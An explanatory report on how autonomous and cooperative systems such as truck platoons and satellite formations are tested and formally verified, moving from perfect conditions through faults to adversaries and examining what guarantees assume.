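# Testing Autonomous Systems Scenario by Scenario, from Perfect Conditions to an Adversary

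## Autonomous systems, cooperation and verification: the basic notions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions during operation, without step-by-step human control. For example, once someone enters an address, an autonomous delivery drone picks its route, steers around a crane that is missing from its map and decides whether the wind allows a landing. The same drone would not be autonomous if a pilot flew it with a joystick. Programs without a physical body can also be autonomous, though robotics researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi et al., 2025) counts only systems with a physical platform that can move through its surroundings.

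A cooperative system consists of several autonomous members that rely on one another's messages or actions to reach a shared goal. The usual example is a platoon of trucks, a close line in which each truck follows the one ahead by radio. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Exploratory Advanced Research Program* (2022) gives the gap between trucks as 50 feet, about 15 metres, which is much less than a human driver could safely keep. The follower burns less fuel because it travels in the leader's slipstream. The radio link makes the short gap tolerable. In a two-truck system from the company Peloton, the trade outlet RCR Wireless reported, the rear truck responds to the front truck's braking in about a tenth of a second. At 90 kilometres per hour, a truck covers 2.5 metres in that time, whereas a driver who took a second and a half to react would cover more than 37 metres, over twice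 the gap.

Road platoons still tend to carry people. In an Ohio project that the magazine Heavy Duty Trucking covered, each truck has a professional driver in the cab, but the second truck steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for parts of the trip. Even so, the second truck's safety depends on a message that only the front truck can send.

### Testing, formal verification and validation

Testing means running a system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases and observing the result. Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of the system's behavior has a stated property in every case the model allows. Validation means checking that the property was the right one to require.

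In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer, a computer scientist who builds verification tools, gave Muehlhauser an example of what testing can miss. He had seen a model of the European Train Control System whose designers had run a few simulations and then set critical values, such as the point at which a train starts to brake. The values worked in those simulations, but a slightly higher speed led to a collision.

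Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to reveal bugs, "but never to show their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds an exception that Dijkstra also allowed. If a program has only finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them can prove the absence of bugs.

Usage varies between fields. At NASA, verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and the evidence can be a test, an inspection or a proof. Validation shows that the product serves its purpose in the environment where people will use it. A truck platoon could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose engineers prove that each truck keeps the required 15 metres from the truck ahead. If no requirement covers a car cutting into the gap, the trucks are still not fit for a motorway, even though the proof is sound.

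Formal verification has two main methods. One is model checking, a technique based on Dijkstra's exception. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis explain in *Model Checking* that an engineer describes the system as a set of states with permitted steps between them and writes the property in a logic that can express "always" and "eventually". A program then searches all the states. If the property fails, most such programs return a counterexample, which is a run of the system that ends in the failure. Engineers value counterexamples for finding mistakes.

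Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A robot has two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow a path if there is one. The property to check is that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. The robot may or may not believe there is an obstacle, and may or may not believe there is a path, which makes four cases. If the path rule has priority, the property fails only when the robot believes there are both. A tester who tried an obstacle alone and then a path alone would see correct behaviour both times. Even a check of all four cases covers only what the robot does given its beliefs, because the model does not include failures such as a camera missing the obstacle.

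Theorem proving works by argument instead of search. A person or a program builds a proof from axioms and rules of inference, and a computer checks each step. One proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as every speed a train might have. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) note in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* that programmers can use a proof assistant, the software for this work, to establish that a whole class of bugs is absent. The drawback has been the labour involved, but AI now does some of it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) concerns a computer-checked version, written by AI agents, of a proof that took 129 pages when Andrew Wiles first published it. In robotics, model checking has been far more common. Of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 130 used it and 18 used theorem proving.

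Both methods examine a model, so testing is still necessary. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but trials on physical hardware then exposed gaps.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee is a claim that a system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. For the platoon, a guarantee might be that no truck touches the one ahead if every braking message arrives within a tenth of a second and every truck's brakes work. The part of a guarantee that describes the world and the other parties is called the environment assumption.

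Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the relation in a way that keeps the model apart from the machine. In words, their formula is:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system, in its real environment, has the property)

A proof establishes the first bracket. The second depends on facts about radios, brakes and roads, which someone has to check in the real world. Proofs do help reveal assumptions, though. Platzer's group had proved that a ground robot avoids stationary obstacles. When they let the obstacles move, the proof no longer worked, and they saw that they needed a limit on obstacle speed. How much of a guarantee remains when an assumption fails is a separate question.

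The properties fall into two main kinds. A safety property states that nothing bad happens, for instance that no two trucks collide. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for instance that the truck joins the platoon or the parcel arrives. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact by treating a run of a system as an endless sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs.

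- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a definite point after which no continuation can put things right. A collision is such a point.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies the property. A truck that has waited an hour to join may still join.

A finite recording can therefore prove a breach of safety but never a breach of liveness. But a requirement with a deadline, such as "the truck joins within sixty seconds", is a safety property by the definition above, because the failure is final once the deadline passes, and a tester with a stopwatch can observe it.

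Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property in their sense combines one safety property with one liveness property. Engineers need both kinds, because trucks that never leave the depot avoid collisions on the motorway but deliver nothing.

In a cooperative system, some properties belong to a single member and others to the whole group. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats obstacle avoidance as a property of a single robot, since that robot's position is enough to check it. Checking that robots keep a safe distance from each other, or that the team stays in radio contact, requires the positions of several robots at once.

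### Scenarios

A scenario is a stated set of conditions, including what the other parties may do, under which engineers test or analyse a system. Perfect conditions are the scenario in which every part works, every message arrives and every party cooperates; engineers also call this scenario "nominal". A disturbance is an unwanted influence that nobody chose, such as wind or radio noise. A fault is a part or member that has stopped working correctly without anyone intending it. An adversary is a party that chooses its actions to make the system fail.

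All three problems can look the same from inside a truck. A braking message may fail to arrive because of noise, a broken transmitter in the vehicle ahead, or someone jamming the channel from the roadside.

Researchers have studied these scenarios unevenly. Li and colleagues collected 321 guarantees from 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024 and labelled each by the kind of property guaranteed, sometimes with several labels. Safety made up 27 per cent of the labels. Robustness, which they define as holding up under bounded disturbances and errors in the model, made up 11 per cent, and security against adversaries 1 per cent. They conclude that most of the work still concerns nominal conditions. The security figure is low partly because they did not survey the specialist security literature, so it reflects mainstream control and verification research more than the field as a whole.

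Farrell and colleagues write that most autonomous systems now in use are reliable only within a set range of conditions, and that this is often a sensible engineering choice. Designers can plan for problems within that range. In one of their examples, a drone for inspecting mines retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal.

### Why verification proceeds in pieces

Ideally, one analysis would cover every member of a system under every condition, but the number of joint states grows too quickly as members are added. If each of n members can be in m states, the group can have mⁿ joint states. For example, if a truck has only ten states, such as cruising, braking or waiting to join, a group of n trucks can have 10ⁿ.

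| What the model includes | Joint states |
|---|---|
| One truck | 10 |
| Two trucks | 100 |
| Six trucks | 1,000,000 |
| Six trucks, and five radio links that each work or fail | 32,000,000 |
| The same, and brakes on each truck that work or fail | 2,048,000,000 |

Ten states is very few. Speed alone, to the nearest kilometre per hour from 0 to 90, has 91 values, and six trucks can combine those in about 570 billion ways. Clarke and colleagues call this growth in the number of states the state explosion problem. Emerson, one of the founders of model checking, estimated that a plain listing can handle around a million states. Since the late 1980s, researchers have found ways to store whole sets of states compactly, and have used them to check some systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states. These methods rely on regularities that not every design has, and theory shows that no method avoids the explosion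 in the worst case.

So engineers divide the work, sometimes by using assumptions to exclude cases. Dennis checked a cruise-control program against a liveness property, which requires that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it must keep returning to a state in which it believes either that accelerating is safe or that it is braking. With no assumptions about the driver, the check covered 4,906 states and took just over 32 minutes. When Dennis assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, it covered 1,677 states and took under nine minutes. But such assumptions can hide errors. The original program could override a driver who accelerated unsafely. When Dennis removed that function, the program still passed under the assumptions about the driver, although it was incorrect without them.

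The other way is to divide the system itself. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, a specialist in the field, told Muehlhauser that the aim is to verify the high-level decision-maker and keep it small, which avoids the vast state space of the whole machine. Engineers can then give each component its own guarantee, which becomes an assumption for the next component. But Sifakis, another founder of model checking, warned that working out the right assumptions can take as much work as checking the whole system at once.

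Dennis describes a vehicle platoon that researchers verified in this way. One check used the complete decision program of a single vehicle, left out timing, and fed the program random facts about its surroundings. It showed that a vehicle never starts to join if it never believes it has received the leader's confirmation. A second check modelled several vehicles and their radio link, with clocks but much simpler decision programs. It showed that if a vehicle receives an agreement from the leader, the platoon member that has to make room has already opened a gap in front of itself. Together the results indicate that no vehicle starts to join before there is room for it.

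That conclusion depends on a link between the two checks: a vehicle believes it has an agreement only if the leader sent one. The simplified programs in the second check left out unexpected events, including agreements that nobody had requested. A forged agreement would meet the first check's condition for joining without creating the gap in the second. Under perfect conditions no one forges messages, so the conclusion holds.

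Engineers usually test a system under perfect conditions first and against an adversary last. Dividing the work by scenario raises the questions of what they can infer about one scenario from a result in another, and whether a system should act differently when an adversary is present.

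## How verification moves from perfect conditions to an adversary

The usual sequence has six steps, each of which keeps the problems of the earlier steps and adds a new one. For a platoon of trucks, the steps are as follows.

| Scenario | What may now happen | What engineers check |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect conditions | Nothing goes wrong | The trucks keep their gaps, and a truck that asks to join does join |
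| Disturbances | Gusts, wet patches and sensor noise, up to a stated limit | The gaps stay above a minimum for every disturbance within the limit |
| Lost messages | Any radio message may arrive late or never | A truck that hears nothing widens its gap in time |
| A faulty member | One truck's brakes, radio or computer stops working correctly | The other trucks notice and stay clear of it |
| An adversary outside the team | Someone without the platoon's security keys jams the radio, forges messages or drives into a gap | The trucks reject forgeries and stay apart, whatever moment the outsider picks |
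| An adversary inside the team | A member with valid keys lies to the others | The honest trucks stay apart, provided there are no more liars than a stated number |

Engineers can demand the most under perfect conditions, where they can require progress (every truck that requests to join is admitted) as well as safety. Once they allow disturbances, the stated limit on those disturbances matters as much as the property being proved. For example, a proof that the gap between trucks never drops below ten metres has little value without a stated limit on how slippery the road may be.

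Lost messages are a particular problem for cooperative systems. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give the example of two rescue robots. One searches a grid for a trapped person, and the other lifts rubble. Model checking showed that the searcher sends a message whenever it finds someone, and that the lifter frees the person whenever it receives such a message. To conclude that anyone found is freed, the researchers had to assume that every message from the searcher reaches the lifter. If the radio drops a message, both robots still behave as proved, but the person stays trapped. A designer could make the searcher repeat its message until the lifter confirms it. The proof would then need only the weaker assumption that some message eventually gets through.

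A faulty truck may go silent or send wrong information. If its speed sensor sticks at 80 kilometres per hour, it will go on reporting 80 while it brakes. Someone at the roadside could forge the same report to cause a crash. A digital signature, which lets the receiver confirm who sent a message, stops the roadside forger. It does not protect against a stuck sensor or an adversary inside the team, because in both cases the signature is genuine. Engineers call a member Byzantine if it may do anything, including send different false information to different partners. To guard against such a member, the other trucks need evidence from elsewhere, such as their own radar.

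If each step keeps the troubles from earlier steps, a proof for a late step also covers the early ones. For example, a proof that the trucks stay apart whatever messages arrive also holds when every message arrives on time. But engineers may drop one trouble when they add another, to keep the analysis from growing too large.

### Satellites in formation

Dennis and colleagues took one control program through part of this sequence and recorded how large each check became. The program runs on a small satellite that flies in formation with others. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes of each pass, so it has to make many decisions on its own. Each satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the program can switch lines if one bursts.

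An ordinary feedback controller steers the satellite, and a separate decision program chooses what to do. The researchers checked only the decision program, using its actual code rather than a simplified model. Information reaches the program as messages from other satellites or as beliefs, which are entries in its memory such as "thruster x is broken". Whenever the program acts, the model checker tries every combination of beliefs and messages from a list the researchers supply. That list defines the scenario. To rule out a failure of thruster x, they leave "thruster x is broken" off the list.

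The first scenario had a single satellite with working thrusters and no messages. The verification assumed that a satellite that asks for a route eventually gets one, and that after following the route it eventually believes it has arrived. Given this, the program always comes to believe that it is holding its place in the middle of a line. The check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds on a laptop. Proving where the satellite actually is would also require proving that its sensors are right.

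Then they let any of the three thrusters fail, and could prove only a weaker property, that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its place or that it has a broken thruster. The check grew to 16,609 states, about 500 times as many as before, and took 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds.

To recover the original property, they also assumed that switching fuel lines cures the fault and that no broken thruster forces the satellite to abandon its manoeuvre. They could then prove again that the satellite comes to believe it is holding its place. This check covered 2,890 states and took 7 minutes and 19 seconds, but it allowed only the x thruster to fail. When they included the conditions for the other two thrusters, the check became too large to construct in a reasonable time.

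For the last stage, the researchers added a leader program that assigns places to four followers. The leader gets all its information from the followers' messages. The researchers checked the leader and a follower separately, using each program's code to work out which messages the other might receive.

| Program | What the researchers proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, one formation | If every follower responds, the leader eventually believes the line has formed | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
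| Leader, one formation | The leader never believes it has given one follower two places at once | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Follower, one formation | The follower reports that it is in place only if it believes so | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| Leader, changing formations | If every follower responds, the leader eventually believes a square has formed | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
| Leader, changing formations | If every follower responds, the leader eventually believes that a line has replaced the square | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

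All of these runs left out thruster failure. The code lets a follower tell the leader either that it is in place or that it has given up because a thruster failed, but the researchers excluded the failure reports "for reasons of efficiency". This reduces the estimated number of combinations the checker has to try each time the leader acts from 2⁸ = 256 to 2⁴ = 16, because each of the four followers has one possible report instead of two.

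The study therefore has results for a lone satellite with a broken thruster and for a team with working thrusters, but not for a team in which one satellite breaks down. A broken follower never reports that it is in place, so the proof about the leader, which assumes that every follower responds, no longer applies.

The researchers also explicitly excluded unknown satellites, corrupted messages and malicious members. The proof that a follower reports truthfully applies only to one particular program. An attacker who replaced that program could report anything, and the leader would have no other information to check the report against.

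Even this limited sequence revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. The team had already tested the satellites in simulation, using a "gremlin" program that broke parts at chosen moments. They had also tested them on a physical rig, where they pushed satellites off course by hand. Model checking found situations for which the program had no plan. For example, a satellite might detect a newly broken thruster after it had abandoned its manoeuvre, or a thruster it had just repaired might report a fault again. The team added plans for these cases.

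### The sequence in military testing

A military aircraft or vehicle can face far too many situations for a check of this kind, so test programmes use the sequence to decide where to focus. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that one autonomous system has billions to trillions of possible combinations of conditions. It advises testers to begin with a single component, such as a target detector and its camera, then test groups of components, then the whole machine, and finally teams of machines.

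At each size the testers repeat the same cycle:

1. They run a very large number of cheap simulations to find where the component works and where it fails.
2. They discard the conditions in which it always succeeds or always fails, since another test there would teach them little.
3. They run a few expensive, realistic tests in the conditions that remain.
4. If the realistic tests disagree with the simulations, they look for the flaw in the simulation, repair it and run the simulations again.
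5. If the two agree, they add components or harder conditions and start a new cycle.

The expensive tests can mix real and simulated parts, which the military calls live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real equipment in a real place. "Virtual" usually means a simulator with a person at the controls, and "constructive" means that the computer supplies the other forces as well. The Department of Defense recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live parts as the system matures. A real aircraft can then fly against simulated missiles, so testers can try a dangerous scenario without anyone firing at the aircraft. Testers can also fly the control software in other aircraft before the final one, starting with a foam hobby plane, then a small drone and later a fighter jet that the Air Force has converted for experiments.

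The guidebook lists adversarial testing as a separate method. Testers use simulated enemy forces, some of them controlled by AI, to look for weaknesses, repeating the search as they learn more about the system. The Department of Defense acknowledges that testers have to assume how an adversary behaves, and that these assumptions may not match real threats. Better data will not easily remove this problem because rival states, unlike the wind, conceal their plans and capabilities and try to mislead observers.

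A system can also meet an adversary that nobody planned for. In a hypothetical case from the guidebook, an autonomous surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS was designed for low-intensity conflict, but commanders later need it in a high-intensity conflict where GPS is denied. The earlier tests could all have been sound, but they didn't cover this scenario because GPS was available throughout. For this reason among others, the guidebook recommends that testing continue after a system enters service, including attacks by "red teams", groups whose job is to make the system fail.

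### Road vehicles and the UN rules

For cars and trucks, regulators have started to write some of these scenarios into law. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new UN regulation as No. 185. It covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers.

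GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers the performance of automated driving systems (ADS) in nominal, critical and failure situations. The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving uses the same three terms. In that regulation, nominal scenarios are foreseeable situations within a vehicle's intended range of use. Critical scenarios are rare or difficult conditions that can force an emergency manoeuvre, such as heavy rain or a misunderstanding between vehicles. Failure scenarios involve a broken part of the vehicle or its driving system. In this report's terms, the three classes run from perfect conditions through disturbances to faults.

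GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a companion proposal for a global technical regulation that would require tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Manufacturers would also have to monitor their vehicles in use and present a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle can drive safely. Under an amendment that GlobalAutoRegs also lists, manufacturers would describe how a vehicle responds to a failure, for instance by switching to a spare system or turning off automated functions.

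None of the three classes depends on whether anyone intends harm. An older rule, UN Regulation 155 on cyber security, in force since 2021, covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's computers and communications. It requires manufacturers to manage the risk of attack throughout a vehicle's life and to test their defences. Its list of threats includes forged radio messages between vehicles in a platoon. This division lets security specialists do work that crash-test engineers could not, but evidence about emergencies and evidence about attacks may come from separate tests. Someone therefore has to decide to test combined cases, such as a forged message that arrives during an emergency stop.

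The cyber security rule also does not cover a driver who uses an ordinary car to block or bully an automated one, because that driver needs no access to the automated car's software.

### Raising the level of confrontation

Researchers can study such a driver by training one in simulation. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a second vehicle, the examiner, whose hostility a tester can set. The examiner can only slow down, keep its speed or speed up. The car under test is not told that the examiner is hostile, or how hostile it is.

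The examiner learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Part of the reward is for obstruction, such as making the test car slow down, braking hard close to it or sitting in its path. Another part is for the examiner's own progress. An angle α between 0 and 90 degrees divides the weight between them:

reward = sin α × (obstruction) + cos α × (own progress) + (adjustments for bad driving and collisions)

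At α = 0 the examiner pursues only its own journey, and at 90 degrees it pursues only obstruction. The researchers used five levels and ran three test cars through a junction without traffic lights. One car follows fixed rules, one learned to drive by trial and error, and one learned the same way but also has a memory of recent events. Each cell in the last three columns gives the percentage of runs with a collision, then the percentage in which the car completed its task.

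| Level | Weight on obstruction | Weight on progress | Rule-based car | Learned car | Learned car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 2 / 98 | 0 / 62 | 30 / 70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 46 | 24 / 76 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 28 / 72 | 44 / 28 | 32 / 66 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 96 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 98 / 0 | 96 / 0 | 98 / 2 |

Guo and colleagues propose starting at the lowest level and going up until the car fails, so that the last level it passes measures its robustness. This graded scale is more informative than a single hostile test, in which all three cars would have scored close to zero. Results also depend on the setting. The rule-based car never completed its task at levels 4 and 5 of the junction, but it did so in 82 and 84 per cent of runs when merging into traffic.

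However, the scale is less smooth than the angle suggests, because the examiner's aim changes between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2 the examiner loses a point for a collision, and from level 3 upwards it gains one. Results at level 3 or above therefore involve a driver who is willing to be hit, and such drivers are presumably much rarer than impatient ones.

The result also depends on how skilful the examiner is. In a separate comparison, the researchers set the level to 3 and tested the learned car against three examiners. The weakest caused collisions in 6 per cent of runs, a better one in 42 per cent and their full design in 96 per cent. The full design caused collisions in only 44 per cent of runs at that level in the five-level trial above, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. A tester who had only the weakest examiner might have approved the car. A pass shows only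 that this particular opponent failed to find a weakness, which is also the problem behind the Pentagon's warning about simulated enemies.

There is an opposite danger too, which is that the test may be impossible to pass. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that many test methods reject vehicles unfairly because they create situations that no vehicle with those brakes and that engine could survive. They define nominal conditions strictly. The vehicle has no defects, nobody attacks it and everyone else obeys the traffic rules. Within those conditions, they calculate in advance whether a safe choice exists. For a car that approaches a junction as another vehicle comes from the side, a test is fair if at least one of these holds:

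- The car can stop before the junction, because its braking distance is no longer than the distance left.
- The car can get to the crossing point before the other vehicle, even if that vehicle travels at the speed limit, and then has room to brake behind any vehicle in front.

Suppose the car is 20 metres from the junction and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop, so the test is fair. At 15 metres per second it needs 22.5 metres, so the test is fair only if the car can get across first. By this standard, a crash at level 5 of the confrontation scale counts against the car only if the car could have avoided it.

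### Whether perfect conditions should come first

The main argument for starting with perfect conditions is that failures there are easy to interpret. If two trucks collide in a simulation with clear weather, working brakes, reliable radio and no attacker, the fault is in the design, or possibly in the simulation. If they first collide in a test that combines rain, a worn brake and a jammed radio, engineers have to rerun the test with each problem removed in turn before they know what to repair.

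Running the simpler checks first also saves time, because any errors they catch are found sooner. The satellite team's first check took 10 seconds, while the check with three unreliable thrusters took well over an hour.

Early results also provide a baseline for later ones. In the confrontation trials, the learned car with memory had collisions in 32 per cent of runs at level 3, but it had already crashed in 30 per cent of runs at level 1, where the examiner mostly did not interfere. The more hostile driving therefore added little to its collision rate. The learned car without memory also had trouble at level 1, where it had no collisions but failed to complete its task more than a third of the time.

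Passing a hard test does not show that real software will pass an easier one, although a proof for hard conditions can cover the easier conditions too. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight publicly available autopilots on merging, lane changes and junctions, looking for cases in which an autopilot passed a test but failed an easier version with more room or more time. Five of the eight had irrational safety failures of this kind, in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of the test cases for the manoeuvres concerned. In a milder example from the confrontation trials, the car with memory crashed less often at level 2 than at level 1. These results show that testers must run the easy tests, but not that they must run them first.

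A careless car can pass an easy test, however. Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe a car that merges onto a main road without ever adjusting its speed. If it travels as fast as the approaching vehicle, and the two can collide only when both are within 5 metres of the merging point, it merges safely whenever their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres. On a quiet road, that will be most of the time. A long record without accidents in good conditions may therefore be weak evidence of how well a car handles conflict.

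The more serious objection to starting with perfect conditions is that by the time anyone considers the adversary, the engineers have already chosen the sensors, the message formats and the rules about which member trusts which. The satellite leader, for example, learns everything from its followers' reports, which is sensible when all the satellites are honest and healthy. To catch a lying follower, it would need a second source of information, perhaps a camera or reports from neighbouring satellites. Adding one could require new hardware, code and proofs, and it is hard to add hardware to a satellite already in orbit. The surveillance aircraft has a similar problem if it navigates only by GPS.

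The Department of Defense warns that safety becomes harder to achieve when developers add monitoring devices after the initial development. It also warns that systems may seem effective in early, tightly controlled tests and then prove ineffective in realistic ones, and that testing only in ideal conditions leads people to overestimate what a system can do.

Supporters of the usual order can answer that engineers need not design in the order they test. They can write the adversary into the requirements from the first day and still run the hostile tests last. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the requirements stage onwards, and it describes a team that was about to fly an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the compulsory safety reviews. Before the flight, the team systematically analysed on paper the commands that the software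 or the human operators might give wrongly, too late or for too long. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. These issues were hazards rather than attacks, so the case supports early analysis in general more than early analysis of adversaries.

This answer is partly right, but it requires the designers to know early what the adversary will be able to do. If they guess wrong, they may harden the design against the wrong opponent. For example, a team that spends its money on resisting forged messages may have none left for a second means of navigation. Someone therefore has to revise the description of the adversary as the project goes on and repeat the tests that depend on it.

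A test can be simple because its scenario is friendly or because its system is small, which also weakens the argument about isolating causes. Showing altered pictures to one camera and its target detector is a hostile test, but the system has so few parts that the cause of a failure is still easy to find. The guidebook's advice to start small is about system size, so testers can follow it and still bring in an adversary at the first component. When the satellite team enlarged the system from one satellite to four satellites and a leader program, it also made the scenario friendlier by removing thruster failures. Each change was reasonable given the computing time, but together they meant that the team did not examine a broken satellite in a working group. A project that keeps a grid of system sizes against the six scenarios can at least see which combinations it has not yet examined.

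## What a guarantee assumes and what is left when the assumption fails

Engineers write a guarantee as an implication, A ⇒ G ("if A, then G"), where A is the assumption about the environment and G is the guaranteed property. In the platoon example, A is that braking messages arrive within a tenth of a second, and G is that the trucks never touch. In logic, A ⇒ G is equivalent to "A is false or G is true", so the guarantee is broken only if the messages arrive in time and the trucks still touch.

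| Messages on time (A) | Trucks stay apart (G) | A ⇒ G |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True |
| Yes | No | False |
| No | Yes | True |
| No | No | True |

A proof of A ⇒ G rules out only the second row. If a message arrives late, the theorem is still true whether or not the trucks collide. In *Being correct is not enough*, Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021) point out that, for specifications in general, a system can behave arbitrarily and still be correct once the assumption fails. The formula also applies to a whole run at once. If A is "messages are always on time", one late message makes A false for the entire run. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) points out that the formula then counts as satisfied even if the system also breaks its guarantee. Strictly, a run with a collision on Monday would satisfy the formula if a message came late on Tuesday.

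### Choosing the assumption

One assumption is weaker than another if it rules out less. For example, assuming that messages arrive within half a second is weaker than assuming they arrive within a tenth of a second. A proof under the weaker assumption covers all the runs covered under the stronger one and additional runs too, so it is harder to find. It may not even exist, because trucks that are safe when messages arrive within a tenth of a second can collide when messages take half a second.

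In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) looked for the weakest assumption about the environment that would let a system meet an otherwise impossible specification. Their method first forbids as few of the environment's moves as it can. It then requires the environment to make some of the remaining moves again and again. For example, a radio channel must get a message through every so often. Finding the smallest set of such required moves is computationally hard, so the method uses a set that small changes cannot shrink further.

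A stronger assumption is sometimes more useful than the weakest one. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) also want assumptions that a vehicle can check while it drives and that a person can understand, even though these may have to be stronger. They warn that a model of city traffic that allows almost any behaviour would produce so many spurious bug reports that engineers could not use it.

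Weakening can also go too far. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) has an abstract example, which works as follows if a truck is waiting to join a platoon. The truck has permission in any second in which the leader confirms by radio, or in which a camera has shown an open gap for two seconds running. The guarantee is that permission keeps coming back. Either of two assumptions is enough for this:

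- In every second there is a radio confirmation or a clear camera view.
- Radio confirmations keep coming, however rarely.

The paper looks for assumptions that are weaker than both and have the form its method needs. The strongest it finds is that one signal or the other keeps coming. This allows a case where the camera shows the gap only every other second, so never twice in a row, and the radio sends nothing. The truck then never gets permission, and no design can change that. Engineers who want to use the weaker assumption therefore have to weaken the guarantee too.

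In synthesis, software searches for a controller that satisfies a given formula. Because A ⇒ G is true whenever A is false, the search may return a controller that makes A false. For example, a follower could flood the radio channel with its own status reports, so that the leader's warnings arrive late. The formula would then be true even if the trucks collided. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) therefore adds goals beyond correctness, one of which is that the system should help the environment meet the assumptions where it can. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) instead studies "ensurable" assumptions, which no strategy of the controller can make false. In the truck example, engineers could assume that if the follower sends at most ten reports a second, warnings arrive on time. Sending more reports does not make this assumption false, so the follower still has to stay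 clear of the truck ahead.

Assume-guarantee reasoning uses one member's guarantee as the next member's assumption, and each member's pair of A and G is called its contract. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) treats everything that neighbours do to a member as a disturbance and computes the largest disturbance the member can tolerate while still doing its job. For two members, the method alternates between them, adjusting what each assumes and guarantees. The resulting contract gives engineers a numerical limit on how much a neighbour may disturb a member before the contract stops applying, but a hostile neighbour may exceed that limit.

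### Two trucks at 90 kilometres per hour

A short calculation shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Two trucks travel at the same speed v. The truck in front starts to brake, slowing by b₁ metres per second every second. The follower starts to brake τ seconds later and slows by b₂. A vehicle that brakes steadily from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, which gives the following distances:

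- The lead truck travels v²/(2b₁).
- The follower travels vτ before its brakes act and v²/(2b₂) afterwards.
- To avoid contact, the follower may travel no farther than the lead truck's distance plus the gap between them.

Rearranging gives the smallest safe gap:

gap = vτ + v²/(2b₂) − v²/(2b₁)

The formula holds when the follower brakes no harder than the lead truck. The follower is then never slower than the lead truck, so the trucks are closest when both have stopped. If the follower brakes harder, the trucks may be closest while both are still moving, which requires a different calculation.

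When two vehicles travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel, and the required gap is the 12.5 metres the rear vehicle covers before it starts to brake. If the front vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear one at only 6 m/s², the required gap grows to 12.5 + 52.1 − 39.1 = 25.5 metres.

| What the engineers assume | Delay | Smallest safe gap |
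|---|---|---|
| A radio warning arrives, and the brakes are equal | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| The follower has only its own sensors, and the brakes are equal | 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
| The follower has only its own sensors, and the lead truck brakes harder | 0.5 s | 25.5 m |

These are minimum distances, at which the bumpers almost touch. With a radio warning and unequal brakes, the formula gives 15.5 metres, of which 13 come from the difference in braking. Radio can therefore remove most of the delay, but it doesn't reduce the extra distance needed by a follower with a heavy load or worn brakes.

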